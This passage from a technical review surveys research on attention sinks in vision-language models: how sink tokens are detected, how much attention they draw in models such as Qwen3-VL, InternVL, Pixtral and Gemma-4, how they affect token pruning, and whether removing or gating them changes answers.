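The denominator is the root mean square of the hidden state, which measures the typical size of its entries. A token with a score of at least 20 counts as a sink. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $D$ is 4,096 and the sink dimensions are 1415 and 2533, the same as in Llama 2.

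Suppose a tabletop patch has the value 12 in coordinate 1415 and 40 in coordinate 2533, and the other 4,094 entries have a root mean square of 0.5. The squares of all 4,096 entries add up to about 2,768, so the root mean square of the whole vector is √(2,768/4,096), or about 0.82. The patch scores 40/0.82, or about 49, which makes it a sink. A patch on the knife with the values 0.8 and 1.5 in those coordinates, and the same entries elsewhere, scores about 3.

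The square of the score divided by $D$ is the fraction of the vector's squared length that lies in that one coordinate. When $D$ is 4,096, a score of 20 means that one coordinate holds 9.8% of the squared length, and the highest possible score is 64. Kang and colleagues chose 20 after plotting the score against attention weight for 100 questions from MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning. The tokens with high attention split into a low-scoring group and a high-scoring group. They also compared thresholds by how much each improved benchmark results when they redistributed attention, so the value partly reflects what suited that method. Some tokens above 20 receive little attention, but they leave these in the sink set because the tokens contribute little.

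The test takes one run of the model and needs only hidden states, which is convenient because fast implementations of attention often don't return the attention weights. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the extreme values appear at layer 2 and persist to the final layer.

A model's sink dimensions come from its language model and stay the same after training on images. They are 2100 and 4743 in LLaVA-1.5-13B and VILA-13B, 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and 3584 in InternVL2-8B. For an unfamiliar model, a researcher can find them by looking for the entries that stand out in the first token's hidden state. A test that uses the wrong dimensions could miss every sink without producing an error message. For example, dimensions 1415 and 2533 exist in Qwen2-VL-7B but are not its sink dimensions.

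Location in the image is a much weaker sign that a token is a sink. In Pascal VOC, a dataset of images with outlined objects, 90.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's sinks lay in the background, but so did 82.9% of all visual tokens. In COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

### Alignment with the text sink's key

A visual token whose key points in the same direction as the text sink's key will attract the same queries. Zhang, Martin and colleagues turn this into a test. They first find the text sink $t^\star$, the text token that receives the most attention from the question at a middle layer. It is the first token of the sequence in Qwen3-VL and Pixtral, but a line break in the system prompt in InternVL3-8B. Then, for each head, they subtract the average key of all visual tokens, $\bar{k}$, from both keys and take the cosine of the angle between them:

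$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{\langle k_j - \bar{k},\; k_{t^\star} - \bar{k} \rangle}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert \, \lVert k_{t^\star} - \bar{k} \rVert}$$

The result, averaged over heads, is the centred cosine. A value of 1 means that the two keys differ from the average visual key in the same direction.

Subtracting the average visual key matters when all visual keys have a large component in common. Suppose keys have only two coordinates, the average visual key is (3, 0) and the text sink's key is (3, 2). Before the subtraction, an ordinary patch with the key (4, 0) has a cosine of 0.83 with the text sink, and a visual sink with the key (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.96. After the average is subtracted from both keys in each pair, the cosines are 0 for the ordinary patch and 1 for the visual sink.

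Zhang and colleagues flag tokens that score above 0.5, but ignore a layer if more than 2% of its visual tokens exceed that threshold. The median score of the sinks was 0.95 to 1.00 in the affected models where every layer can attend to the whole prompt, and 0.56 to 0.87 in the Gemma-4 models, where most layers can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. Target patches and other visual tokens scored near 0.

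In the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models with strong sinks, thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 missed no sinks. At 0.5, about seven tokens per image passed in Qwen3-VL-8B, and four of them met the 100-times rule. The other three are probably weaker sinks, because they received 10 to 100 times the uniform share of attention and their keys were just as closely aligned. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 let 84 tokens through. Pixtral-12B has a single sink, but about ten tokens passed at 0.5, and only thresholds above 0.8 isolated the sink.

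The test involves running the prompt through the model once, saving the keys, and doing a small calculation per layer. It requires access to the model's internals, but not a second question or a list of sink dimensions.

### Six detectors on the same sinks

Zhang and colleagues compared six properties as sink detectors on V*. They used the 100-times rule with boxes to decide which tokens were sinks. Seven of the ten models they measured had enough sinks for the comparison. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen sink above a randomly chosen other token, so 50% is chance.

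| Property used as detector | Mean AUC (%) | Lowest AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Long hidden state | 80.1 | 25.0 |
| Short value vector | 72.0 | 8.0 |
| Short key vector | 77.4 | 49.0 |
| Similar attention scores from every question token | 78.4 | 65.0 |
| Plain cosine with the text sink's key | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Centred cosine with the text sink's key | 99.9 | 99.0 |

Results differ between model families, which the averages don't show. The length of the hidden state separates sinks from other tokens almost perfectly in Qwen3-VL-8B and 4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, but its AUC falls to 44% in Gemma-4-E4B and 25% in Gemma-4-E2B. Looking for short value vectors also fails in Gemma-4, because its sinks have value vectors of ordinary length.

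The comparison isn't quite a test of Kang and colleagues' score because it uses the length of the whole hidden state instead of singling out the sink dimensions. In LLaVA, a token can reach a score of 20 when one coordinate holds a tenth of the hidden state's squared length, and that coordinate makes the vector only about 5% longer. The table therefore isn't enough to determine how well the score would work in Gemma-4.

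Even with a high AUC, some ordinary tokens can rank above sinks. A Gemma-4 image has about 1,080 visual tokens, so at an AUC of 99%, about ten ordinary tokens can still rank above a sink. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the top $k$ tokens by centred cosine were sinks, where $k$ is the number of sinks in the image. The proportion was 99% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 95% in InternVL3.5-8B, but 61% in Gemma-4-12B and 7% in Gemma-4-E2B. In the two smallest Gemma-4 models, later layers also reuse keys from earlier ones, so the keys and attention weights being compared come from different layers. The centred cosine is the best first choice for models whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt, but in Gemma-4 its results need checking against the attention weights.

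### How much attention the sinks hold in ten models

Zhang and colleagues excluded the first quarter of each model's layers, then picked the layer where sinks take the largest share of the attention on the image. The figures below come from that layer, so they are maxima rather than averages over the model. HR-Bench has no boxes, so every token above the threshold counts as a sink there.

| Model | Language model | Sinks per image, V* | Attention relative to uniform, V* | Sinks' share of image attention, V* (%) | Same share, HR-Bench 4K (%) |
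|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 1,259× | 66 | 69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 1,049× | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 163× | 12 | 17 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 342× | 24 | 41 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 151× | 8 | 10 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 93× | 2 | 7 |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 2,093× | 76 | 79 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 205× | 63 | 62 |
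| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 444× | 66 | 66 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 488× | 81 | 83 |

Zhang and colleagues call a model sink-bearing if its V* share exceeds 15%, which excludes Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and InternVL3-8B. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and their V* shares are 2% and 24%. A result for one VLM may therefore not hold for another with the same encoder.

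Some of the tokens that account for the small shares may not be sinks of the same kind. InternVL3.5-2B reaches its 8% share at layer 7 through one token, which is no longer a sink by layer 8. The centred cosine between that token's key and the text sink's key is −0.03, so the two keys have almost no similarity.

### Thresholds that don't carry over

The 100-times rule is easier to meet when an image has more visual tokens, because the uniform share of attention is smaller. Between V* and HR-Bench 4K, the number of visual tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B rises from about 3,300 to 12,200. The attention on its sinks rises from 1,259 to 4,626 times uniform, although their share of the image attention barely changes. A token needs 3% of the image attention to cross the threshold on V*, but only 0.8% on HR-Bench. This probably helps explain why Qwen3-VL-2B has no sinks on V* but passes the 15% cut-off on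 HR-Bench. In Gemma-4, with 1,080 visual tokens, the threshold is 9% of the image attention. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of tokens to 261, the threshold rose to 38%, so the count of sinks could fall simply because the threshold was higher.

Token norms also differ widely in scale between image encoders, so a fixed cut-off for finding sinks doesn't carry over from one encoder to another. *SinkPruner* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) found that most tokens leaving the encoder had norms below 60, while about 1% had norms between 60 and 250. A cut-off of 60 would flag every token in one of the other encoders and none in another. *SinkPruner* instead ranks the tokens of each image by norm and takes the top 1%, which is six of LLaVA's 576. This rule needs no adjustment for a new encoder, but it selects 1% of the tokens even if the encoder has no outliers.

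### Position and padding

Attention also varies with a token's position in the sequence. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) averaged text-to-image attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B over many images and found that it rises steeply towards the end of the visual tokens. Because these tokens run row by row from the top, the bottom of every picture receives extra attention. The overlap test would count those patches as prompt-invariant, even if neither their content nor their keys make them sinks.

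Zhao and colleagues model the trend with an exponential curve and divide each token's attention $a_i$ by it:

$$f(x) = \mu e^{\sigma x}, \qquad \hat{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{f(i/L)}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position among the $L$ visual tokens, and a least-squares fit gives $\mu$ and $\sigma$. With a $\sigma$ of 1.5, for example, the last patch would receive about 4.5 times as much attention as the first from position alone. Dividing by the average attention at each position would be simpler, but those averages are noisy and apply to only one grid size.

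Running the model on a different image usually distinguishes a sink from the positional trend. The trend is smooth and stays in the same place, whereas a sink is an isolated patch that receives far more attention than its neighbours, and its location generally depends on the image. Pixtral-12B is an exception, because its one sink occupies the same grid position for every image, at every layer except the first few. In that model, the sink can be identified by its extreme attention and aligned key.

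Padding causes a related error. When software pads a 640 by 480 pixel photograph to a square with blank bands, a quarter of the visual tokens contain no picture. Zhao and colleagues found that the decoder often gives these tokens inflated attention, and they set the tokens' scores to zero. Padding tokens can meet the definition of a sink, but preprocessing already records their positions, and counting them as detected sinks would make the figures depend on the shape of the photographs.

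The pattern differs in video models, where Sun, Shen and colleagues report in *AdaTP* that attention favours both ends of the visual token sequence and the same positions in successive frames. Removing sinks also leaves some positional bias. After Zhang and colleagues removed them, the most-attended token in late layers still fell on the outer edge of the grid several times more often than chance.

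### What this does to token pruning

Pruning methods delete visual tokens to save computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. FastV (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive at an early layer and drops the lowest. If attention favours sinks, padding and the bottom of the picture, such a method keeps those tokens and discards patches that may be needed to answer the question.

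Zhao and colleagues applied their position and padding corrections together to six attention-based pruning methods, each keeping 128 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 visual tokens. Without pruning, the model averages 63.1 over ten benchmarks and scores 85.9 on POPE.

| Pruning method | Ten-benchmark average, before | After correction | POPE, before | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 59.6 | 62.5 | 72.0 | 83.1 |
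| PyramidDrop | 60.5 | 61.6 | 80.8 | 84.3 |
| SparseVLM | 62.0 | 62.4 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| HiMAP | 59.0 | 61.4 | 75.5 | 80.5 |
| TokenCarve | 61.5 | 61.9 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| iLLaVA | 59.7 | 61.7 | 77.1 | 81.4 |

FastV recovers most of what it lost. SparseVLM and TokenCarve gain the least, perhaps because they rely less on raw attention. SparseVLM uses only the text tokens most relevant to the image, and TokenCarve combines attention with a score for the information in each token.

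Another response, taken by *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* (2025), is to select tokens by visual cues because the text's attention is a poor guide to which tokens matter. Zhao and colleagues object that such a method cannot tell which patches the question is about. Visual cues also have sinks. Several pruners rank patches by the attention they receive from the encoder's CLS token, a vector that summarises the whole image. Li and colleagues found that this attention is consistently highest for the high-norm outliers. These patches closely resemble their neighbours in the picture, and their vectors are nearly identical to one another, so keeping them all stores the same content several times.

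SinkPruner averages the outliers, the top 1% of tokens by norm, into a single token before the decoder receives the image. This preserves any information they hold about the whole image. From the rest, it keeps tokens with high CLS attention and filters out those that are too similar. In the decoder's early layers, it then ranks the remaining tokens by attention from the text. With 89% of the visual tokens removed, LLaVA-1.5 kept 96.5% of its original performance and Qwen2.5-VL kept 91.8%. The proportion of sink tokens in the decoder fell by about 73%. The performance figures are for the whole method, so they do not isolate the benefit of averaging the outliers.

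Zhang, Martin and colleagues found no benefit from excluding sinks when they pruned Qwen3-VL-8B. They ranked its visual tokens at layer 20 and kept only the top half or quarter after that layer. Ranking by the raw attention map kept the sinks, and ranking by a corrected map dropped them at the quarter setting, but accuracy on V* was 73% and the answers were identical in every case. A quarter of the 3,300 tokens is more than 800, so keeping four sinks displaces almost no other tokens. SinkPruner's 89% reduction leaves LLaVA with only 64 tokens, and six outliers would take up nearly a tenth of them. Pruning at layer 20 of 36 also happens after the middle layers have begun to extract information from the image, whereas SinkPruner removes most tokens before the decoder starts.

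Pruning results also depend on the benchmark. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found in *D²Pruner* that existing pruning methods perform adequately on general image understanding but fail badly when the model has to locate fine details. A model can still answer a question about the overall scene after losing most patches, but the answer to a question about a small sign may depend on two or three of them.

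## Where sink tokens come from and whether the model uses what they hold

An encoder sink is a patch that leaves the image encoder with an unusually long vector, as the outliers in DINOv2 do, and then draws attention in the decoder. A decoder sink looks ordinary when it leaves the encoder and becomes a sink only inside the decoder. Studies that disagree about whether sinks matter have often examined different kinds, so it helps to know where a sink came from before testing whether the model uses the information it holds.

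### Sinks from the encoder and sinks from the decoder

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, followed encoder sinks into the decoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Most of the 576 visual tokens had a norm below 60 in the encoder, but three to five per image exceeded 100, and these received about seven times as much attention as the others while the decoder wrote its answer. Over 1,000 image-question pairs, an encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, a decoder sink 1.27%, and any other visual token 0.15%. These figures add up to about 100% when multiplied by the usual number of each kind of token, so they appear to be shares of the attention on the image. If so, both kinds of sink received roughly seven times what each token would get if that attention were spread evenly. This is far below the 100-times threshold of Zhang, Martin and colleagues, who measured each model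 at the layer where its sinks are strongest.

The two kinds also differ at the decoder's second-to-last layer, where encoder sinks had extreme values in coordinates 982, 2494 and 3263, while decoder sinks had them in 1415 and 2533, the sink dimensions of Llama 2. Kang and colleagues' score uses only 1415 and 2533, so it should find mainly decoder sinks.

In *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted the visual tokens of the same model into three groups. Encoder sinks had a value of at least 60 in coordinate 650 of CLIP's output. Decoder sinks fell below 60 there but reached at least 20 in coordinate 2533 at some decoder layer. The remaining tokens formed the third group. Across 300 GQA questions, images had an average of 2.6 encoder sinks and, from layer 2 onwards, about seven decoder sinks per layer.

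They also traced how each kind forms. An encoder sink develops a spike in coordinate 650 as it passes through CLIP. The projector then multiplies the vector by learned matrices without adding the original back, which spreads the spike over all the output coordinates. The token's vector is therefore long when it reaches the decoder, but no single entry is extreme. A decoder sink enters the decoder with a vector of normal length, and the feed-forward blocks of the first layers write extreme values into the same coordinates that are extreme in the text sink. The residual stream carries those values to the end of the decoder.

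Encoder sinks and decoder sinks are less distinct in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has a different encoder (SigLIP) and language model (Qwen2). The tokens that later became decoder sinks already had raised values in other coordinates, such as 192 and 833, when they left the encoder. By layer 4 of the decoder, both they and the encoder sinks had extreme values in coordinate 458, one of Qwen2's sink dimensions, so an encoder sink can also become a decoder sink.

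Training also affects encoder sinks. Luo and colleagues tracked these tokens through the training of a 3B model with a frozen encoder. No coordinate stood out while they trained only the projector. Early in the fine-tuning of the whole decoder, one coordinate reached 44, while the next largest was 18, and it stayed dominant.

### Nearly the same vector in every image

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, compared sinks across images before the decoder had processed them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the tokens that would become decoder sinks already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 from one image to the next. Encoder sinks, averaged within each image, had a similarity above 0.99 over 1,000 images. This is consistent with the finding that decoder sinks look ordinary when they enter the decoder. Choi and colleagues measured the size of one coordinate, while Fan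 and colleagues measured direction, and a vector of normal length can still point the same way in every image.

The feed-forward block of layer 2 then aligns the decoder sinks almost exactly with the first text token. When Fan and colleagues skipped that block for these tokens, the alignment did not occur, and the model's average benchmark score was 52.8 instead of 52.7. So the decoder seems to have learned to pick out a particular kind of token to use as a second text sink, but it does not need this second sink to answer.

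Fan and colleagues also searched the vocabulary for the word whose embedding lies closest to each group. The decoder sinks were closest to "jav" and the encoder sinks to "igh", neither of which describes anything in a picture. They conclude that both kinds are placeholders without image-specific content. They also found a much larger group of tokens, which they call dead, that were also nearly independent of the image but received little attention. Sinks and dead tokens together made up about 40% of the input.

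### What the language model contributes

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but use different language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and their sink shares are 2% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that the language model largely determines whether a VLM has strong sinks. The text sink's position also depends only on the language model.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the two models were also trained separately and InternVL3.5 ran with a system prompt meant for reasoning. The family of the language model isn't the whole explanation, since Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B both use small versions of Qwen3 and have only weak sinks. In the larger Qwen3-based models, sinks appear around the middle of the decoder, whereas the extreme values in LLaVA-1.5-7B are there from layer 2.

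Direct edits to the keys give stronger evidence. On 20 V* images, at the layer where each model's sinks are strongest, Zhang and colleagues took the visual tokens whose keys pointed along the text sink's key and removed that part of each key:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \langle k_j, \hat{u} \rangle\, \hat{u}$$

$\hat{u}$ is the unit vector along the text sink's key. As a control, they removed the part along a random direction instead. They also ran the experiment in reverse by giving the text sink's key to eight random visual tokens, and the control for this was a random key of the same length. The table shows the percentage of image attention that the edited tokens received.

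| Model | Sinks, unedited | Sink direction removed | Random direction removed | Eight random tokens, given the text sink's key | Eight random tokens, given a random key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68 | 0 | 66 | 97 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 0 | 74 | 95 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 0 | 35 | 96 | 9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49 | 0 | 49 | 91 | 1 |

The eight random tokens received almost no attention before the edit, so any patch can become a sink if it has the right key. A sink that loses this part of its key stops being one.

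Pixtral-12B needed a different version of the edit. Most of its visual tokens have keys that point away from the text sink, so a key whose component along $\hat{u}$ is zero still stands out. Setting the component to zero only reduced the sink's share from 49% to 25%, and doing the same to random tokens turned them into sinks with 56% of the image attention. Zhang and colleagues instead set the component to the median of all the visual tokens, which produced the figures in the table.

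Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, tested whether a sink token attracts attention because of its key or its value. They blocked attention to the text sink, copied either its key or its value to another prompt token before the image, and measured how much attention that token received from the last prompt token. Copying the key raised this attention substantially in all four models they tried. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, it rose from about 0.02% to at least 3%. Copying the value left it close to its level in a run without copying. The receiving token was not part of the image, so the experiment concerns sinks in general, but the result agrees with the edits to visual tokens.

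Zhu and colleagues also showed that the direction affects tokens that are not sinks. If $u$ is the sink-key direction and $k_j^{\perp}$ the rest of the key, the attention score of token $j$ for the query $q$ splits into two parts, with $c$ a positive scaling constant:

$$z_j = c\, q^\top k_j^{\perp} + (k_j^\top u)\, c\, q^\top u$$

Suppose $c\,q^\top u$ is 2 and a patch of the knife has a component of 0.5 along $u$. The component then adds 1 to the patch's score. Tripling it raises that contribution to 3, which multiplies the patch's softmax numerator by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Tripling a component of −0.5 would divide the numerator by the same factor. Across the four models, boosting positive components raised attention on average, and boosting negative ones lowered it. Sinks are therefore extreme cases of a property that every token has to some degree, its component along $u$.

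The key-copying result is for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. InternVL3-8B also has a Qwen2.5 language model but has almost no visual sinks. A language model can have a key direction that attracts attention without any image patch ending up in that direction. Whether patches end up there probably also depends on the projector and multimodal training.

### A bias, a brake on mixing, or an effect of position

These experiments explain how a token becomes a sink. Why language models develop sinks at all is a separate question, with several proposed answers. Zhang and colleagues follow Xiangming Gu and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that the text sink's key acts as a bias, a constant that attracts every query whatever its content. If the sink $s$ receives weight $\alpha_s$ and its value is close to zero, the head's output is

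$$y_i \approx (1 - \alpha_s) \sum_{j \neq s} \frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{1 - \alpha_s}\, v_j$$

The sum is the output the head would produce without the sink, and $1 - \alpha_s$ scales it. With 20% of the weight on the sink, for example, the head writes that output at 80% of its size. Sun and colleagues found that the extreme hidden-state values act as constants, which fits this account.

Federico Barbero and colleagues (2025) explain sinks as protection against over-mixing. Attention makes each token's vector a little more like those of the tokens it attends to, and over many layers the differences between tokens could disappear. In a simplified example, two tokens hold the values 0 and 10, and each layer reduces the difference by 10%. After 32 layers the difference is 0.34. If heads put most of their attention on a sink, so that each layer reduces the difference by only 1%, 7.2 remains. This explanation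 is compatible with the bias account, which describes how a sink weakens a head's effect but not why that would be useful.

A third explanation starts from rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. As a result, attention tends to weaken as tokens get farther apart. According to Zhang and colleagues, *What Drives Attention Sinks?* (2026) attributes visual sinks to this decay. But the decay is smooth, so it cannot by itself explain why one patch receives hundreds of times more attention than its neighbours, or why the sink's location usually changes with the image. Key copying doesn't rule out a role for position, because Zhu and colleagues copied keys after the rotation, which gave the receiving token the text sink's apparent position along with its content.

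### What happens to the answers when the sinks are gone

Kang and colleagues blocked attention from text tokens to visual sinks, and performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens caused a significant drop. That drop is surprising if the number was close to Choi and colleagues' seven, because seven tokens are only 1.2% of LLaVA's image tokens, and pruning methods remove far more with a modest loss in performance. Kang and colleagues also measured the length of the vector that each visual token adds to the text tokens' residual stream. Sinks added much shorter vectors than other visual tokens did, despite their larger attention weights.

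Their masking test still lets the sinks influence other visual tokens. Fan and colleagues instead deleted the sinks from the decoder's input. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 52.7 across general, text-reading, vision-centred and hallucination benchmarks before the deletion, 52.7 without decoder sinks, 52.8 without encoder sinks and 52.8 without either. The attention that decoder sinks had held moved to text sinks in the system prompt.

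Zhang and colleagues found the same movement in newer models with a gentler method. At every layer, they flagged visual tokens whose keys were closely aligned with the text sink's key and moved the aligned part to the median of the visual tokens:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(\langle k_j, \hat{u} \rangle - \operatorname{median}_{j' \in I}\, \langle k_{j'}, \hat{u} \rangle\right)\hat{u}$$

The token keeps its value and its place in the sequence, and the only change is that it no longer attracts extra attention. The table gives the results on V*. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities for the first answer token changed, with 0 meaning no change.

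| Model | Text sink's share of attention (%) | Accuracy (%) | Same answer (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 73 → 73 | 99 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 73 → 73 | 98 | 0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 71 → 68 | 94 | 0.001 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 50 → 50 | 97 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 63 → 63 | 68 → 61 | 81 | 0.039 |

In the four models with strong sinks, the freed attention went back to the text sink and none of it went to the target region. This is why Zhang and colleagues call the attention "borrowed". Forcing the freed attention onto the image instead also left accuracy unchanged.

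The effect on the output is small because the sinks' value vectors are short and point in much the same direction as the text sink's. In these four models, a sink's value vector is less than a tenth as long as a typical visual token's, and its cosine similarity to the text sink's is 0.7 to 0.8. Removing the sinks' contribution from a head's output barely changed the output's direction (cosine of at least 0.98).

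The small change at the first token did not grow during longer answers when Zhang and colleagues tested InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B on 60 V* questions. They applied the edit at every step for up to 192 tokens of reasoning, and the divergence stayed at a few thousandths with no upward trend. This was about ten times the difference from running the unedited model with another implementation of attention, so the edit has an effect, but a very small one.

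Qwen3-VL-2B lost seven points on V* and 13 to 14 on HR-Bench because the edit created a new sink, so these losses don't show that the model relies on its existing sinks. At layer 2, the edit moved some weakly aligned tokens to the median, and the resulting sink received nearly 1,000 times the uniform share of attention. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers, the model scored 65%, compared with 66% in a second run of the unedited model.

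### What encoder sinks contain

Luo and colleagues argue the opposite about encoder sinks, which they consider useful summaries of the image. They ran each visual token through LLaVA's decoder in isolation and looked at which words it predicted. The encoder sinks mostly produced "cat" on 300 pictures of cats and "person" on 300 pictures of people. Other visual tokens produced far fewer words related to the main object.

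They also trained linear classifiers on the encoder's output, using 4,000 COCO images for training and 1,000 for testing. One classifier received the average of the image's encoder sinks, and another received the average of five other tokens chosen at random. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Property | Chance | CLIP, other tokens | CLIP, sinks | SigLIP, other tokens | SigLIP, sinks |
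|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class of the object | 10 | 51.2 | 86.5 | 64.7 | 85.0 |
| Brightness of the image | 25 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 51.5 | 72.2 |
| Number of objects | 25 | 44.7 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 59.9 |
| Quadrant that holds the object | 25 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 |

Sinks contain information about what the image shows but little about where things are, much as Darcet and colleagues found in DINOv2. Comparing them with five random patches makes the sinks look more useful than they are, because five patches out of several hundred may miss the object entirely, whereas the decoder has all the patches.

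Choi and colleagues extended the test into the decoder with CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. Both encoder and decoder sinks predicted the number, size, colour and shape of the objects better than five random tokens did, and the information persisted through all 32 layers. Other tokens gradually came to match the sinks in predicting colour and shape.

Sinks can be nearly identical across images and still hold the information these probes detect. Suppose every sink is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a part that depends on the image. If the image-dependent parts for two images are unrelated, a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the sinks allows those parts to have length 1, and 0.95 allows length 2.3. A classifier trained on many images can subtract the shared part and use the rest. However, a successful probe doesn't show that the decoder uses this information.

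### DIYSink

To test whether this information helps with real questions, Luo and colleagues gave the decoder either only the encoder sinks or only the other visual tokens. They used 600 image-question pairs and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much the question depended on the whole scene. The sinks alone gave strong results on global tasks, but the model did better without them on local tasks. The paper defines global tasks as those with simple images, including geometric diagrams, so these questions are not always about a whole scene. The model may also answer some questions from the text alone, and a run without any image would be the natural baseline for checking this.

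Luo and colleagues first tried to use the encoder sinks without training, by moving them to the front of the visual tokens so that every later token could attend to them. Four models gained 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.8 points on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with figures. The test has 1,000 questions, so a gain of 0.4 points is four questions.

Their larger proposal, DIYSink, requires retraining the model. It has two projectors, one for encoder sinks and one for all other visual tokens, on the theory that a single projector cannot translate such different vectors well. It also decides which tokens to use for each question. In one version, a prompted reasoning step classifies the image and the question to determine whether the decoder receives only sinks, only other tokens, or both. In the other, a small network computes a weight for each group of tokens from the question's text. Each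 score in the first group below is an average over GQA, ScienceQA, TextVQA and MMMU, which tests college-level subjects.

| Model | Average, baseline | Average, prompted choice | Average, learned weights | MathVista, baseline | MathVista, prompted choice | MathVista, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA, Qwen2-0.5B | 48.3 | 49.0 | 49.1 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| TinyLLaVA, Phi-2 (3B) | 48.6 | 52.2 | 54.3 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
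| TinyLLaVA, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 30.4 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| LLaVA-7B, Vicuna | 56.5 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 26.0 | 26.4 | 26.6 |

The gains are consistent but uneven. LLaVA-7B hardly changed, while the Phi-2 model improved most, from a weak baseline that scored 51.1 on GQA, below the 58.0 of the model with the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B. Most of the Phi-2 model's improvement came from the second projector, not from choosing tokens. On MME, the projector alone raised the score from 1,455 to 1,679, and adding the learned weights raised it to 1,682. DIYSink is therefore good evidence that a model can benefit from training that treats encoder sinks separately, but it doesn't show that an ordinary VLM, with one projector for everything, relies on them.

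### Global context against local detail

Choi and colleagues looked for such reliance in an ordinary model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, by strengthening or weakening encoder sinks one layer at a time. They multiplied the sinks' keys by a coefficient $\rho$ and the keys of all other visual tokens by $1 - \rho$. For each layer, they tried eleven values of $\rho$ from 0 to 1 and kept the best one for each question type in two benchmarks, MMStar (perception, reasoning, mathematics and science) and CV-Bench (counting, depth, distance and spatial relations).

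The best setting depended on the task. On questions about fine detail, the right balance in layers 4 to 7 raised accuracy by up to 6.5 points. Strengthening the sinks in the same layers raised accuracy on logical reasoning by up to 7.1 points, but strengthening them in late layers lowered it. On questions about the general content of the picture (coarse perception), every adjustment lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.3 points. Choi and colleagues conclude that sinks supply global context and can crowd out local evidence.

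These results are hard to interpret because no setting reproduces the unedited model. The two coefficients always add up to 1, while in the unedited model both are 1, so even the middle setting halves every visual key. Shrinking a key also shrinks its attention score toward zero, which lowers a positive score (from 4 to 2, say) but raises a negative one (from −4 to −2), so a smaller coefficient does not always mean less attention. The losses on coarse perception could therefore come from disturbing all the visual keys rather than from the balance between sinks and the rest. Choosing the best of eleven settings on the test questions also inflates the gains. The largest gain, 12 points, was in science and technology, where the unedited model scored 17%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

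Choi and colleagues' layer-wise sink gating avoids choosing settings on the test questions. A small network computes $\rho$ for the next layer from the hidden state of the last input token. They trained it on 10,000 general examples and left the rest of the model frozen. A gate at layer 10 improved MMStar by 0.7 points and CV-Bench by 2.1, and gates at five layers improved them by 1.6 and 3.1. A general-purpose adapter at layer 10 with the same number of parameters as the gate also improved MMStar by 0.7 points but lowered CV-Bench by 5.3, so the design of the gate matters.

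The gate's learned values are more informative than the gains. At layer 10, it set $\rho$ to about 0.05 for counting and spatial relations, 0.20 for depth and distance, and 0.30 to 0.45 for the MMStar categories. This order fits the idea that reasoning needs sinks more than local perception does. But every value is below 0.5, so the gate scaled the encoder sinks down relative to the other visual tokens in all ten categories.

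Gating decoder sinks also gave gains, of 1.1 and 1.8 points, so the effect is not specific to encoder sinks. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the similar information in both kinds of sink. The effect may also be smaller in better models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scores 62% on MMStar against 33% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and even the best of the eleven settings improved most categories by at most 2 or 3 points.

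### Gemma-4

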